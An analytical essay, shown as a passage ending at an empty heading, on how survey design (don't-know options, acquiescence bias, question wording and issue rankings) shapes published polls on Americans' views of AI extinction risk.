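Annenberg asked the same people both of its questions about regulation. A third weren't sure which level of government should take the lead, but only 1% weren't sure whether government had done too little or too much. A difference this large suggests that respondents saw a "not sure" option on only one of the questions, though one may also be easier than the other. Neutral answers also affect how many people are recorded as unsure. When Annenberg asked about building data centers in people's own area, 30% chose "neither"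 and nobody was recorded as unsure.

When polls offer a "not sure" option, people with the least experience of AI choose it most often. In the summer of 2026, 15% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month weren't sure what effect it would have on the country, compared with 5% of heavy users. So people who answer "not sure" do seem to have had less reason to form an opinion.

Suppose a poll without a don't-know option finds that 50% of people are concerned about AI extinction. Suppose also that adding that option would lead 22 in every 100 to say they had no opinion, a typical effect on ordinary survey questions. The share concerned would fall to 28% if all 22 had previously said they were concerned, and would stay at 50% if none of them had. A pollster who then recalculated the percentages without the don't-knows could publish anything from 36% to 64%. A split-ballot experiment, which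 offers the option to only half the sample, would show where in this range the result lies.

### Thinking it likely and voting on something else

In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, Jain found that only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and put AI in their top two.

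If the two answers were unrelated, 6% of the 27% would have given both, or 1.6% of all voters. So people who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a leading issue, at about 7% compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the true overlap could be from about 1% to 3% of voters. At 3% the connection would be clearer, but nearly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely would still have left AI out of their top two issues.

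Few voters put AI first in other polls, too. In the news outlet Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of likely voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% placed it first or second. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), those figures were 2% and 4%. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a June survey in which 2,000 registered voters named the most important political issue in their own words. The economy led with 34%. AI didn't have its own category, so any mentions of it must have been counted in the 6% for "other" or under a broader heading such as the economy.

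AI still seems to have been well down the list of voters' concerns in the autumn, after warnings about it had filled the news. The day before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the leading priorities in Gallup's polling. After the election, voters in Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) wanted the new Congress to give high priority to lowering costs (86%), ending the Iran war (71%) and reining in the immigration agency ICE (55%).

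None of this rules out a modest rise, since AI could have gone from 4% to 10% in Puck's ranking without coming near the top. The results also depend on the form of the question. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, but voters who rate issues one at a time can call several very important. In a ranking, AI can rise only if something else falls. If every voter considered AI the third most important issue, it would score zero on a question about the top two.

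People who think extinction likely but vote on other issues may still have a real opinion about it, because a subject can rank very low as a voting issue even when many people have views on it. Climate change is an example. In YouGov's poll, 34% chose it as one of the most likely causes of extinction, but only 1% of voters in the Napolitan News Service survey named climate as the most important issue. Americans have argued about climate change for decades, and few people would infer from that 1% that most of them have no opinion on it. The comparison isn't perfect, because people can choose climate change from a list of likely causes without thinking that extinction is likely.

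Voters also have sensible reasons to rank a remote danger below food prices. High prices hurt them now, and they can expect a government to do something about prices before the next election. Those who fear AI may also not see a party to vote for. In a July 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Low importance is still some evidence of nonattitudes, because Converse's interviews suggest that answers are likely to be less steady on a subject that hardly anyone raises unprompted. The rankings also weaken the claim that the public demands action on extinction, even if the 27% answered sincerely.

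Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects of AI in their own lives, and compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular, but they hadn't shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. On this view, people have an opinion about AI and may act on it once something happens. In the same discussion, the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, argued that public opinion on AI was still forming and that nothing about it was stable. If Demsas is right, the abortion comparison fits less well, because many Americans had held firm views on abortion for decades before 2022.

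### Asking the same people again

People who already have an opinion about AI extinction, even one that hasn't yet mattered to them, should answer much the same way from one interview to the next, unlike people who are still forming one. But nobody seems to have published results from a panel that asked the same people about AI extinction more than once. YouGov and the Existential Risk Observatory report trends, but they compare separate samples.

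The closest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked 1,241 people in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The share expecting a negative impact fell only slightly, from 41.9% to 39.5%. But a fair number of people must have changed their answers, because the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first predicted the second perfectly.

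This is much steadier than the answers Converse studied. When 65% of people take the same side twice on an evenly divided two-sided question, the correlation is only 0.30 (2 × 0.65 − 1). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Annenberg used a five-point scale and waited four months between interviews, while Converse waited two years. But a shorter wait wouldn't make random answers any steadier, and a correlation of 0.64 implies far fewer of them than 0.30 does. The 0.64 figure leaves out some of the people most likely to lack an opinion. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 panel members, apparently because the others said they weren't sure in at least one of the interviews.

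Annenberg also asked how often people had used AI in the past month, which they should know. Their answers had a correlation of 0.66 between interviews, compared with 0.64 for their expectations about AI. Some people will have changed their habits, which would lower the 0.66. Even so, people's expectations were nearly as steady as their reports of their own behaviour, which is hard to explain if most of them had no opinion.

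Answers about new data centers in people's own area were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, so many people had evidently changed their minds, mostly in one direction. Low stability can therefore mean that people are forming opinions, as Demsas suggested, or that they have none.

Answers about extinction could well be less steady than either. People can see a data center going up near their home, and most have some experience of using AI, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Even a high correlation between earlier and later answers might only reflect a lasting distrust of AI. A panel could allow for this by asking about both extinction and AI in general in each interview. If people's earlier answers about extinction didn't help predict their later ones after accounting for their general feelings about AI, there would be little sign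 that they had a separate opinion about extinction.

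## Checking for agreement with whatever is stated

Some people with no opinion on AI extinction will agree with whatever statement the pollster presents, and would have agreed just as readily with its opposite. This tendency, called acquiescence, also affects "true or false" and "yes or no" questions. It pulls results towards whichever side the pollster stated, whereas random answers pull them towards 50%.

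Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, describe three explanations for acquiescence, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike friction. Others take the statement to be the pollster's own view and defer to it, particularly if they think the pollster has higher social status. Others agree by default, because it takes less effort than working out what they think. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one theory in which agreeing is easier because people first accept a statement in order to understand it and need further effort to reconsider and reject it, so anyone who stops early will agree.

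If people agree out of politeness, this should inflate agreement on every subject. Hill and Roberts (2021) suggest, in a draft of the study described below, that deference should matter less in online surveys, which have no interviewer to defer to. Agreeing by default should be most common on subjects people have never thought about, so it is the biggest worry for a question about AI extinction.

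### Asking the question both ways

To detect acquiescence, a pollster can show a random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If people answer only according to their beliefs, the share who agree with the original should equal the share who disagree with the opposite.

Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tried this with 53 questions in six online surveys in the United States and China. The questions were about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, and many came from earlier studies. One statement was that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and its reversal was that he had not. In the main surveys, each respondent saw a mixture of original and reversed statements. Hill and Roberts counted "not sure" as not holding the belief, whichever version the person saw.

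On 52 of the 53 questions, more people seemed to hold the belief when they saw the original statement. Some of the gaps were tiny, but others exceeded 40 points. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22% disagreed with the reverse statement, that he had kept the discovery to himself. He had alerted Congress, so acquiescence here made the public look better informed than it was.

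Researchers had seldom guarded against acquiescence. Hill and Roberts found 28 published studies that asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement. Twenty-seven of them used agree-disagree, true-false or yes-no answers, and none randomly reversed the statements.

In Hill and Roberts's model, a person's answer is their belief plus a bias for the original statement, and their belief minus that bias for the reversed statement, where disagreeing counts as holding the belief. The average of the two results is therefore the corrected share, and half the gap between them is the bias. For the FBI question, the corrected share is (64 + 22)/2 = 43%, and the bias is (64 − 22)/2 = 21 points.

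The correction works only if the bias is equally strong in both directions. Hill and Roberts say they haven't tested this assumption and advise researchers to publish the two results separately as well as the corrected figure.

The assumption is doubtful for rare beliefs. Suppose 20% of people agree with anything, while the other 80% answer sincerely, and 5% of the sincere group hold a rare belief. Then 24% will agree with the original statement (the 20% plus 4% who mean it), and 4% will disagree with the reversed one. The correction gives 14%, almost three times the true 5%, because it effectively counts half of the people who agree with anything as believers. If the sincere group were evenly divided, the two results would be 60% and 40%, and the correction would give the right answer, 50%. So the correction is more trustworthy for opinions that about half the public holds, and probably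 leaves estimates of rare beliefs too high.

Acquiescence also inflates estimates of rare beliefs the most. In the same example, it adds 19 points to the estimate for the belief that 5% hold but only 10 points for the belief that half hold, since half of the people who agree with anything would have agreed with the second belief anyway.

Writing an exact opposite can be difficult. Only one question had a gap in the other direction, of 12.5 points. Its original statement was that American officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they wanted a war in the Middle East, and the reversed version was that officials tried to prevent the attacks and did not want a war. Someone who thinks officials failed to notice the danger could reject both, and rejecting the reversed version would count as believing the conspiracy theory. Hill and Roberts also suspect that their wording was at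 fault. But clumsy wording can't explain the main result, because when they kept only the 35 questions with clear opposites, every gap was in the expected direction and the average bias was slightly larger.

In an appendix, Hill and Roberts (2022) put the average bias at 6.8 points on the American questions and 11.5 points on the Chinese ones. These figures must be half-gaps, like the 21 points for the FBI question. If 6.8 points were the average full gap, the gaps on the 36 American questions would total about 245 points, but the gaps that Hill and Roberts report individually imply a larger total. The average American gap was therefore about 13.6 points. The bias may have been larger in China because several questions there were about American conspiracy theories that few respondents had heard of. That would fit the idea that people agree by default when they don't know.

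### Careless respondents

Hill and Roberts at first reported that less educated people were more prone to acquiescence, as earlier researchers had found. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for missing information. When Hill and Roberts (2025) removed these values, the relationship reversed, and people who said they were highly educated were the most prone to acquiescence. The main results didn't change.

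In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had alerted them to the error, investigated the odd result. In August 2025 they put 20 statements, in original or reversed form, to 2,193 people on the platform that had supplied the 2020 American sample and to 3,036 people on a higher-quality panel. The average gap on the old platform was 11.7 points, not far from the 14.7 points in the 2020 data. On the better panel it was 4.9 points, and education made no difference.

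Their explanation is that some people on the old platform were inattentive or lying about themselves. Someone who claims a postgraduate degree to qualify for a paid survey may well click through the questions without reading them. On the old platform, self-described postgraduates were unusually likely to agree both with false claims that suited Democrats and with ones that suited Republicans, which is hard to explain by political bias.

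The two samples answered the same statements in the same month, so more than half of the gap on the old platform probably came from the quality of its respondents. Ordinary people's readiness to agree seems to be a smaller problem than Hill and Roberts's averages suggest, and careless respondents seem to be a bigger one.

Pollsters often try to remove careless respondents with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right. Only 41% of people on the old platform passed every part of the check that Cruz and colleagues used, compared with 66% on the better panel. The odd relationship with education was weaker among those who passed every part, but it persisted. Letting people answer "not sure" didn't help either, and on the better panel the gap was if anything wider with that option.

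Pew Research Center's findings on habitual yes-sayers in opt-in samples support the same conclusion. Suppose that 3% of the public holds a belief and that 8% of a sample, the share Pew found, say yes to everything. The poll would report that about 11% hold the belief. Among respondents under 30, Pew's share of yes-sayers was 15%, so the poll would report about 18% for that group. Young people would look unusually credulous even though they were no more likely than anyone else to hold the belief. If 60% of the public held the belief, an 8% share of yes-sayers would raise the reported figure only to 63%.

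Acquiescence can also exaggerate political differences. In Hill and Roberts's American survey, the relationship between people's ideology and their belief in the most widely reported false headlines was 45% weaker with reversed statements. Liberals and conservatives could therefore differ in their agreement with a statement about AI partly because they differ in how readily they agree with statements that suit their side.

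### What 59% agreement with the CAIS statement means

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans recruited through Prolific whether they agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It estimated from 2,407 usable responses that 59% of American adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

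Rethink Priorities randomised whether the list of answers began with agreement or disagreement. This guards against bias from people who choose the first answer they see, but not from people who are inclined to agree wherever that answer appears. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and estimated that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. But someone who goes along with a statement can support it as easily as agree with it, so the similar result is little evidence against acquiescence. The results may also be similar because the same respondents answered both questions and some wanted to be consistent.

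Rethink Priorities didn't test a reversed statement, so the size of the bias is unknown. The table uses Hill and Roberts's correction to show how the 59% would change under different assumptions about the bias. Every row is hypothetical, since the assumed biases come from surveys on other subjects.

| Assumed bias | Where the assumption comes from | Corrected agreement | Share who would disagree with a reversed statement |
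|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No acquiescence | 59% | 59% |
| 2.5 points | Half the gap on Cruz and colleagues' better panel | 57% | 54% |
| 6.8 points | Hill and Roberts's American average | 52% | 45% |
| 14 points | Hill and Roberts's question on accepting election results | 45% | 31% |
| 21 points | Hill and Roberts's question on the FBI director | 38% | 17% |

An average bias would leave a bare majority in agreement, and a bias above 9 points would remove that majority. The question about elections may be the closest match to the CAIS statement, because it was also about what people should do. Eighty percent agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. Most Americans had probably never considered whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas in December 2020 they had just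 lived through a disputed election. That could make acquiescence stronger for the CAIS statement, although political controversy could also have distorted the gap between the two wordings of the election question.

Other evidence suggests a smaller bias. Rethink Priorities excluded people who failed attention checks. Pew found that careless yes-saying was especially common among young adults, so if it had produced much of the 59%, the youngest group should have agreed more than others. Rethink Priorities instead estimated that agreement was lowest among people aged 18 to 24.

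Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the whole lead of agreement (59%) over disagreement (26%). For the two sides to be equal, 16.5% of the public would have to have agreed with a statement they actually disagreed with (59 − 16.5 = 26 + 16.5). More Americans therefore probably favoured the statement than opposed it in June 2023, but it is less certain that a majority did.

### What people disagreed with

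Even sincere agreement with the CAIS statement is hard to interpret, because the statement combines several claims. It implies that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce the risk, that doing so should be a global priority, and that this priority belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone might accept the first claim and reject the last, but can give only one answer.

In a follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers. It then grouped the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

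| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will remain under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The danger is science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed, or about 7% of all respondents, said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction. More may have thought so, because the researchers counted only explicit statements, and someone who expects AI to remain under control presumably doesn't expect it to wipe out humanity. But many people objected mainly to the comparison with other risks. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought that climate change was more urgent, or that AI should be "carefully used and monitored" even though it wouldn't cause extinction.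 Readers who are told only that 26% disagreed may assume that they all dismissed the danger.

Among people who disagreed with the statement, younger ones were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). This may help explain why the youngest adults agreed least in the June survey. They may have objected to ranking AI alongside other problems, while finding extinction no less plausible than older adults did.

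These explanations were short, the sample was unweighted, and people don't always know why they gave an answer. Rethink Priorities also didn't sort the explanations of people who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. Agreeing doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks extinction is likely, either. In the June survey, half of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or less.

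The statement is also hard to reverse because it combines more than one claim. Suppose a pollster asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who considers it a global priority, but a lesser one than nuclear war, might disagree with both versions. Such answers would lower agreement with the original and raise disagreement with the reversed version, narrowing the gap between the two that indicates acquiescence. A pollster could largely avoid this by asking about each claim separately.

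### Questions that don't state an answer

Another way to avoid acquiescence is to stop asking people whether they agree. Saris and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they agree that their health is excellent. A survey could instead ask them to rate their health, with answers from "excellent" to "bad". This is an item-specific question, because its answers name the thing the researcher wants to measure. For AI, the pollster could replace "Do you agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction?" with "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and offer answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely".

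Item-specific questions also save people a step. To say whether they agree that they are "generally a happy person", respondents have to work out that the question is about how often they are happy, decide how often that is, and then translate that into a degree of agreement. The translation can go wrong. Someone may disagree because they are usually unhappy, because they are usually neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are always happy and "generally" is too weak. Some people also use "strongly disagree" for an extreme position, and others use it to show that they are sure. So a person could strongly disagree that AI is likely to cause extinction because they think it impossible, or because they are quite sure that the chance is only one in five.

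Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topics twice, in different formats and about an hour apart. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in answers reflected real differences in opinion rather than random error or people's habits in using the answer scale, and expressed this as a quality score from 0 to 1.

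In an experiment in 14 countries, item-specific questions asked people how often doctors treat patients as equals and how often they discuss treatments before deciding on one. These questions scored about 0.75. Agree-disagree versions scored about 0.4 for statements that doctors "usually" did these things and about 0.2 for statements with the word "rarely". In a second experiment, about people's own jobs, item-specific questions scored about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for questions that asked how true a statement was.

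The doctors experiment included a third question, on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version scored 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the statement with "usually". Saris and colleagues suggest that respondents couldn't answer it well because patients don't know what doctors leave out. People don't know whether AI will cause extinction either, and a clearer answer scale can't give an opinion to someone who has none, so this exception may be a better guide to AI polls than the other results.

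Later research is less favourable to item-specific questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that rewriting questions as item-specific ones improves the data. In a 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy*, five studies favoured item-specific questions on reliability (how free answers are from random error), two favoured agree-disagree questions and two found no difference. On validity (how well answers measure what they are supposed to), three studies favoured item-specific questions, none favoured agree-disagree questions and six found no consistent difference. The University of Wisconsin's survey centre (UWSC) also describes the evidence as more mixed than one might expect.

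Much of this disagreement matters less for polls on AI extinction than it first appears. Researchers often care whether questions rank people correctly, say from least to most trusting, or predict their behavior. Agree-disagree questions can do this fairly well even if everyone's agreement is somewhat inflated. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* makes a similar distinction: the format can inflate the share of people who endorse a statement, but its effect on how well answers correlate with other measures is less clear. News reports about AI extinction usually quote the share, so inflation is a serious problem for them even if the format is harmless for other purposes.

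Item-specific questions can still bias answers towards one side. A question about how likely AI is to cause extinction mentions extinction but not survival. Hill and Roberts asked some respondents how likely various factual claims were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rewarded them for accuracy. In the American surveys, the average probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to between 106% and 146%, instead of 100%. A poll that asks for the probability of extinction could come out too high in the same way. To test for this, the pollster could ask a random half of the sample how likely it is that AI will *not* cause extinction, and check whether the two halves' averages add up to 100%.

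### Which AI polls are affected

Polls on the CAIS statement are the most exposed to acquiescence bias, because they ask people to agree with a sentence that sounds reasonable and that many prominent scientists have signed. They include Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey and the polling in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Comparing the same people's agreement before and after an event is safer than relying on either figure alone, since a bias that stays the same will cancel out. Readers can't always tell the question format from a headline. A report that 61% of Americans "believe" AI is an existential threat, as in coverage of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, could come from an agree-disagree question or another kind, and readers have to check the wording to find out.

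Monmouth, Quinnipiac and YouGov asked people how worried or concerned they were. These questions are item-specific. The answers range from a lot of concern to none, so respondents have no statement to agree with. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 question on how likely AI was to cause extinction is also item-specific, but it may share the problem that Hill and Roberts found with probabilities.

Careless respondents can affect any of these polls, especially those with opt-in samples, but they can't explain most of the concern that YouGov has found. If 8% of its respondents in April 2023 had been careless and had all said they were concerned, concern among the other 92% would have been 41% instead of the published 46%. If they had instead chosen answers at random, so that half of them appeared concerned, concern among the rest would still have been about 46%.

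Careless answers distort small percentages much more. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, 9% thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. If 8% of the sample had carelessly picked one of the higher answers, only about 1% of the others would have held that view. That is an extreme assumption, but far fewer careless respondents would still distort the result. Monmouth's telephone poll of a random sample should have had fewer of them, though its respondents may have deferred to the interviewer.

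## Checking what "concerned" and "could" mean

Even a question that avoids acquiescence measures only what its answer options describe. Pollsters have measured at least five things: how concerned people are about extinction from AI, how likely they think it is, whether they think it possible at all, how much they worry about AI in daily life, and how much priority they want governments to give it. News reports often treat all these polls as measures of the same belief, but someone can score high on one measure and low on another without contradicting themselves.

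### Three readings of "concerned"

YouGov asks how concerned people are, if at all, by the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), which reports Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, points out that respondents could answer based on how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they actually feel, or a mix of all three. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and feels no anxiety about it could answer "not at all concerned" if they were thinking about probability or their own feelings, but "very concerned" if they were thinking about how bad the outcome would be.

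YouGov's second poll of April 2023 gives some idea of which readings people used, because it asked about the likelihood of nine possible causes of extinction and how concerned people were about each. The table shows six of the causes.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
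| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Likelihood clearly affects how concerned people say they are. All of these causes end with the human race gone, so people thinking only about how bad that would be should have been about equally concerned about each one. Instead, they were far more concerned about nuclear weapons than about aliens, and for most causes the two columns are close. But people can evidently tell likelihood and concern apart when they have a reason to. At least 20% of Americans thought an act of God was likely to end humanity and didn't say they were concerned about it, perhaps because they saw it as part of a divine plan or as something nobody could prevent.

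For AI, many of the same people are probably in both the 46% and the 44%, but the totals don't prove it. They add up to only 90%, so it is arithmetically possible that nobody gave both answers.

Before mentioning any cause, YouGov also asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. 43% were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than for AI and far fewer than for nuclear weapons. This makes no sense if concern measures probability, because extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from one of them. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it. But people may partly have been reporting how they felt about the cause. Someone who hates nuclear weapons may say they are concerned about nuclear extinction even if they rarely think about extinction.

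One in ten respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including aliens. These people account for 10 of the 46 percentage points for concern about AI.

Pollsters can avoid some of this confusion by asking about likelihood and severity separately. The Center for the Governance of AI, a research group, did so in an earlier American survey of "global risks". *Appendix B*, the questionnaire, defines these as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. *Appendix C* reports that people thought harmful consequences of AI nearly as likely as trouble from weapons of mass destruction (45% compared with 49%, on average), but rated AI's impact much lower (2.29 compared with 3.04). A single question about concern would not have shown that the two risks differed mainly in how bad people thought they would be.

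"Concerned" seems to mean anxious for only some respondents. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 23% chose "scared" from a list of words for how they felt about advances in AI. At least 22% were therefore concerned about extinction without calling themselves scared of AI. Respondents to the same survey also used "very concerned" selectively, with 18% choosing it for extinction and 63% for misleading deepfakes.

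### Concerned without worrying

Rethink Priorities tried to measure active worry separately. Its April 2023 survey asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on their life and on society. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

Rethink Priorities' question covered every bad effect of AI, including lost jobs, whereas YouGov's covered only extinction. If both had measured the same kind of feeling, more people should have reported it to Rethink Priorities. But only 28% told Rethink Priorities they worried a fair amount or more, while 46% told YouGov they were concerned. The polls took place within a week of each other, but they used different opt-in samples, which may explain part of the gap. If both results are right for the whole public, at least 18% of Americans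 (46% minus 28%) were concerned about extinction from AI but worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. That is about four in ten of those concerned about extinction.

Someone who lives near a fault line may think a devastating earthquake somewhat likely, be concerned about it when a pollster brings it up, and go for weeks without thinking about it. In the same way, a person could sincerely give all three of the April 2023 answers about AI.

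Low daily worry is therefore poor evidence that people dismiss the danger. Elsey and Moss note that they had no figures for worry about other issues, and most Americans might also have said they worried little about nuclear war. The measure also isn't specific to extinction. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation was more closely related to worry than the belief that AI might cause extinction was. Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and that people may think more about problems they can do something about.

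In its June 2023 survey, which was designed to take about four minutes, Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,407 people about several of these things, so differences between their answers can't come from the date or the sample.

| What people said in June 2023 | Estimated share of American adults |
|---|---|
| The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above zero | 87% |
| Reducing the risk should be a global priority (the CAIS statement) | 59% |
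| The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 15% or more | 50% |
| They worry about AI's negative effects more than a little in daily life | 32% |

A journalist could have used any of these rows to describe how many Americans take AI extinction seriously. At least 27% of the public agreed with the CAIS statement but worried no more than a little (59% in the second row minus 32% in the fourth). Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction was around 1%, so many of the 87% in the first row thought extinction possible but very unlikely. YouGov similarly found in April that only 10% called extinction from AI impossible.

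Questions about policy priority are the least direct measure of belief. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want that without expecting AI to escape, just as they want aircraft inspected without expecting a crash. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, so this result doesn't show that control mattered more to them than jobs. People can also think extinction likely and still give it low priority, as most of the voters who thought it likely did in *The Argument*'s poll.

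### From "could potentially threaten" to "likely"

Pollsters also have to choose which claim people respond to. The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest. Each follows from the one below it, so anyone who accepts the last should logically accept the rest. Quinnipiac's wording is from its announcement, and Politico's and *The Argument*'s are from published accounts of the results, so the wording in the questionnaires may differ slightly.

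| Claim | Poll | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI might come to endanger human survival |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Monmouth, 2015 and 2023 | Much the same, without "potentially" |
| Advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | Politico, September 2026 | AI might go beyond endangering humanity and destroy it |
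| It is possible that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, since 2023 | There might be nobody left on Earth |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | *The Argument*, June 2026 | Extinction is likely as well as possible |

The first claim is very hard to deny. "Could", "potentially" and "threaten" each allow for the harm never happening, so someone who rejected the claim would have to think there was no real way for AI to put human survival at risk. Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll could still say they weren't concerned, and 25% did.

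YouGov asks about the *possibility* that AI will end the human race, which weakens the "will". Its wording differs from Quinnipiac's mainly in the outcome, because a threat to survival can pass without ending the human race. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than either. Some people may take it to mean that everyone dies, and others that civilization collapses or that people lose what makes life worth living.

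Claims with a strong verb and a mild outcome don't fit this order. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried in September 2026 that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". One fatal accident would make that true. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54% of Americans in an earlier Quinnipiac poll thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. Someone who expected AI to cause mass unemployment but no deaths would probably have been among the 54%. The Hill's headline also changed the article's "will" to "could".

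News reports can make several of these claims from a single poll result. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* quotes a Reuters report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023. Within a few sentences, Reuters described the result as showing that AI could put humanity's future at risk, that 61% believed it could threaten civilization, and that 61% believed it posed risks to humanity. Slashdot's headline dropped the "could", and Business Insider wrote of an existential threat. These claims aren't interchangeable, because civilization could fall while hundreds of millions of people survived. Reuters added that 22% "disagreed", which suggests an agree-disagree question and therefore some acquiescence.

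Sometimes even the original answers are unclear. In the Politico poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). They may have meant that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it would almost certainly be able to.

### Whether the wording explains the differences

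The wording "could potentially threaten" may not be why Quinnipiac's 73% is high. More people should agree with a weaker claim, but their answers aren't always logically consistent. YouGov, for example, found more people concerned about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general. It is also impossible to predict from logic alone how much a change of verb will affect the result, and many respondents may hear "could" and "will" as much the same thing.

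A split-ballot experiment would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one that varies these verbs or outcomes in a poll of the public. YouGov's April 2023 experiment varied the wording of its question about pausing AI development, but not its question about extinction.

The nearest equivalent is a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording includes futures in which everyone survives but permanently loses control. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, another limited the period to 100 years, and the third asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause it. The third outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable,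 but researchers gave it higher probabilities. If experts do this, the public's answers may not follow the order in the table either. The experiment can't show the effect of "could" or "threaten", because all three versions asked for a probability.

Without such an experiment, the effect of wording can't be separated from the other differences between polls. YouGov's 45% in April 2026 was 28 points below Quinnipiac's 73% in September, but 18% of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding these people from both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points. The remaining gap could come from the wording, the different samples, or the warnings about rogue AI agents that people heard between the two polls.

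*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges this problem. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered a similar question. The paper attributes the difference to several factors whose effects can't be separated: the audience had chosen to attend, the populations differed, the organisers had added a phrase to the question and given people ranges to choose from, and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

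### In defence of the concern question

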